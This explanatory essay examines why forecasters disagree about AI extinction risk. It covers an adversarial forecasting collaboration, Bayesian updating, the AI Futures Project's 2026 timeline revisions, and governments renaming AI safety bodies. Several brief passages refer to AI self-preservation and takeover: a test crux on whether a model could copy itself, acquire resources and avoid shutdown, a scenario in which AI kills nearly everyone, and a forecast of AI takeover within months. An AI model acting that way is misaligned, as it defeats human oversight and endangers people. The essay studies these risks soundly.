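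Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because by the end each side could summarize the other's best arguments much as that side did. The skeptics argued that killing everyone is hard and would take many unlikely steps. The concerned group thought controlling a much more intelligent system is an unsolved technical problem, and that companies have incentives to be careless.

Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of the disagreement. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair on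 opposite sides from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

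Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many animal species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in long chains of theoretical reasoning than the skeptics, who wanted to see a real demonstration of danger.

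Loyalty to a group may also help early views persist. Both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that surprising new evidence has appeared. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group could keep its early view for a long time.

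### Can it be reasonable not to budge?

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if perfectly rational people have the same prior probabilities and all know each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. People who start with different beliefs about how fast the world changes do not meet Aumann's conditions.

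Under Bayes' rule, such people can stay far apart even after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a concerned researcher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and a skeptic puts it at 0.1 percent. A test then produces a result five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, so both should multiply their odds by five. The researcher's odds go from 1:3 to 5:3, or about 63 percent. The skeptic's go from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5 percent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 62.

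A skeptic's low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect to change their mind. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1 percent therefore can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later reaching 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already brings the average to 0.1 percent. This means a consistent skeptic will always look hard to persuade before the evidence arrives.

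People can also disagree about more than probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements by whether the disputed premise is definitional, factual, causal or moral. New data might settle a dispute about a factual premise, but it would not settle one about a moral premise.

Holding firm does not prove that participants were biased or that they reasoned well. Their near-term predictions are a better check on their reasoning, because some can now be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress,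 the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

Anyone whose low estimate of the danger depended on slow progress should have revised it after those results. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had not relied on progress being slow through 2100, since both sides thought that AI better than humans at nearly all economically useful thinking would probably arrive by then. The institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of long-term risk. Near-term results therefore don't yet show which side is right about extinction.

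The amount of change in the AI project may not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Researchers could settle most of those disputes with an experiment, so it is less surprising that views about 2100 resisted change.

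### Forecasts that moved in 2026

Events have changed some forecasters' views much more than debate did. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The group revised its forecasts several times in 2026.

| Date | Revision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February | Progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace | Grades for the scenario's 2025 predictions |
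| April | AI that replaces a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2028, not late 2029 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI could complete |
| August | Forecasts became slightly shorter | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers |
| November | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing |

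The dates in the April row come from Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most prominent forecaster. The April and November milestones differ, so the table does not show one date moving steadily closer.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the rapid takeoff in their scenario would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at its 2025 pace. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent of the scenario's.

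The April revision relied mostly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from 5.5 months to 4. Over a year, the length would grow about 4.5-fold at the old rate and eightfold at the new one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found little reason to change their dates but were somewhat more confident in them.

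The forecasters sharply revised their August forecasts less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November. Kokotajlo had previously put even odds on AI replacing the best human researchers before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

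A revision this fast is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts cling to their first forecasts. But the new date was close to the first one the group published, as the group acknowledged in the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A critic could say that the group's members accepted METR's report so readily because it supported their original forecast. However, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved well past 2027 before it moved back, and the group had published a low grade for its own scenario. The group's case still depends heavily on one estimate, which METR thought could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

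Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The article attributes the concern to AI speeding up research, since faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes many skeptics. People are more likely to announce a changed view than an unchanged one, so a list of revisions can't show how common they are.

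### A nearer date is not a greater danger

Someone can expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. A simple formula separates the two beliefs, if we assume that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

risk by 2100 = chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

Almost all of the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration was about what powerful AI would do. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Dividing each group's final estimate of the overall risk by its estimate of arrival gives a rough value for the risk if powerful AI arrives by 2100, which is about 0.13 percent for the skeptics (0.12 ÷ 0.90) and 23 percent for the concerned group (20 ÷ 0.88). If the skeptics had become certain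 that powerful AI would arrive by then, their estimate of the overall risk would have risen only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent.

The surveys by Grace and colleagues show the same separation. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at all tasks moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimates of extinction risk stayed at 5 and 10 percent. On a broader question about the long-run effects of such machines, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. Answers to several questions about a sudden acceleration in progress have hardly changed since 2016. In all three surveys, for example, the median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become explosively fast within two years of machines reaching that level.

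News can also push beliefs about AI timelines and AI risk in opposite directions. In spring 2023, GPT-4 made powerful AI look closer, but some concerned forecasters lowered their estimates of the danger because governments had begun to react.

Lifland and colleagues argue that an earlier date can still increase the danger by leaving less time to prepare. They think companies are not on track to make such a powerful AI researcher share human goals, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But the group was alarmed long before November, since one ending of "AI 2027" had AI killing nearly everyone. METR's report mainly changed how soon they expected the danger to come, and they kept their first view of what the danger was through every revision of the date.

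### From "safety" to "action", "impact" and "security"

Policymakers rarely publish probabilities, so researchers have to infer their views from speeches, laws and official names. Governments changed those names quickly after 2023.

| Date | Government | Name |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit |
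| February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit |
| February 2025 | United Kingdom | The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | United States | The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit |

The word "safety" could have disappeared from the summit titles without any official changing their mind about the dangers of AI, because each summit had a different main host with its own reasons for holding it. France, for instance, also used the Paris summit to attract investment in AI.

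The institutes are a better test, because each stayed within one country. A Conservative government founded Britain's institute in 2023, and a Labour government later renamed it. Labour ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI helping people build chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, the Trump administration renamed the Biden administration's institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, but the renamed center was still meant to examine risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

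Much of the work therefore continued under the new names, and both governments kept experts on some of the most severe dangers. But they dropped the broad sense of "safety", which had covered discrimination as well as weapons. In Entman's terms, they defined the problem more narrowly and chose remedies to match, replacing fairness audits with tests for weapons risks.

A change of government also makes it difficult to tell a changed belief from a changed political interest. The officials who renamed the US institute may not have revised their views, because most of them were not the people who had founded it. Even when the same person changes position, the reason can be political. President Trump went from calling fears of AI a "hoax" to accepting some guardrails within about two months. A national election was approaching, and there was no public sign of what evidence, if any, had persuaded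 him.

Politicians can also adopt a warning for their own purposes. Nextgov/FCW reported that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke about human extinction in his victory speech in November 2026. He attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" for building themselves bunkers while warning that their AI could wipe people out. Ossoff may well believe the warning, but the line also works as criticism of rich executives, even for a listener who thinks extinction is impossible.

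Researchers could test whether new evidence or political interest changed politicians' positions by following the same politicians over time. If new evidence changed their beliefs, members of both parties should change position after the same event, including those who gain nothing by doing so. If political interest was the cause, they should change position when their party, voters or donors do, even in months when little happens in AI. Spending is more informative than vocabulary, because a government that still privately feared AI would have reason to keep paying for tests after it stopped using the word "safety".

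Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 project lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe because policymakers and the public seemed to be taking it seriously. The project ended that May, before the summits and institutes changed their names. If those forecasters came to think that governments' interest had been mostly political and had since faded, they would have to raise their estimates again by the same reasoning.
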